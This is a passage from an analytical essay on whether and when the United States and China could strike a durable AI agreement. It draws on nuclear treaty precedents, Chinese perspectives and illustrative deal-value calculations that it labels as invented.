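Nuclear precedents may persuade Chinese negotiators less than Americans expect, because the end of the Cold War looks different from Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's opinion article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes mentioning American–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for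 the Soviet Union." Both are American accounts of Chinese opinion.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that, according to some Chinese observers, Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. If this pattern is real, an agreement signed now would last only until the United States no longer needed it, which is Fearon's commitment problem from the weaker side's point of view.

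Chinese critics also say that if Washington were truly worried, it would regulate its own companies first. Regulation would be more convincing than a speech because it would require a sacrifice. Kokotajlo's proposal that the United States regulate first would answer this criticism. China could send a similar signal by limiting its own leading companies before being asked.

The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons shows that Chinese positions can change, since Beijing had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear forces. According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, unofficial experts kept the talks going under both Democratic and Republican administrations. Tsinghua CISS reports that similar unofficial talks now cover loss of control. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in May 2026, which AI Safety in China covered under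 the title *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

### How long a deal would last

The longest-lasting precedent is the pair of treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for most of the period from 1994 to 2026. Inspections under the second, New START, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A separate dispute ended this cooperation, even though both countries still had good reason to limit their arsenals.

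The Iran nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits, so better verification would not have prevented the withdrawal. President Obama had made the agreement without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. An American president could adopt Plan A and a successor could abandon it just as quickly.

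The AI Futures Project estimates a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman. The risk would be about the same if two incoming presidents each had a 28% chance of abandoning the deal. A deal that began in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and Xi would turn 87 in 2040. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that American bureaucratic leadership also turns over every four years. It argues that an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can test models and set thresholds.

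A deal that may collapse can still be worth signing. If the 66–34 split in the example has a 48% chance of collapsing into the original race, it is worth about 61% to the United States and 29% to China, which is better for both than racing at once. But if the collapse leads to a faster race with a 40% risk of disaster, the deal's value to the United States falls to about 54%. That is worse than racing at once, so Washington should refuse it. Forethought's warning about the extra chips that would accumulate under Plan A is therefore relevant to the decision to sign.

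This favours obligations that governments can reverse without leaving the world in more danger. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions, backed by outside arbitration, notice periods for withdrawal and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. These protections are sensible, but a gradual approach could be too slow if AI research speeds up.

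### Before the lead is clear, in a crisis, or after a win

The best moment to sign depends on how much both sides fear disaster and how quickly their relative strength is changing. The numbers in this table are again invented:

| Moment | Feared risk of disaster | American chance of winning | Value of racing (US / China) | American shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lead is clear | 10% | 50% | 45% / 45% | 45–55% |
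| During a crisis | 40% | 70% | 42% / 18% | 42–82% |
| After the United States has safely won | None | Already won | 100% / 0% | None below 100% |

Promises are easiest to believe before either side has a clear lead, because neither knows that it will become strong enough not to need the deal. Inspectors also have fewer chips to find then. But governments that see only a small danger have little to gain from a deal, and slight overconfidence on both sides is enough to prevent one. The end of 2026 resembles this early period in some ways, since the measured gap between the two countries is only a few months.

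A crisis makes many more deals possible. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. A frightened Senate might accept terms it would have rejected a year earlier. But a crisis leaves little time to build inspection equipment, and if recursive self-improvement has begun, the balance of power could change within weeks. China might have good reason to doubt that any American promise would last. Friedman (not Milton) already thinks Plan A moves too fast, because it goes from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's chips in about three years.

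After one side has won, the other has almost nothing to trade and no way to hold the winner to an agreement. Aschenbrenner's late offer has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed conditional treaty would combine the first two moments, because each government would accept the terms before knowing who would be ahead when the limits took effect. Whichever government was ahead would then have to honour the terms when it was most tempted to break them.
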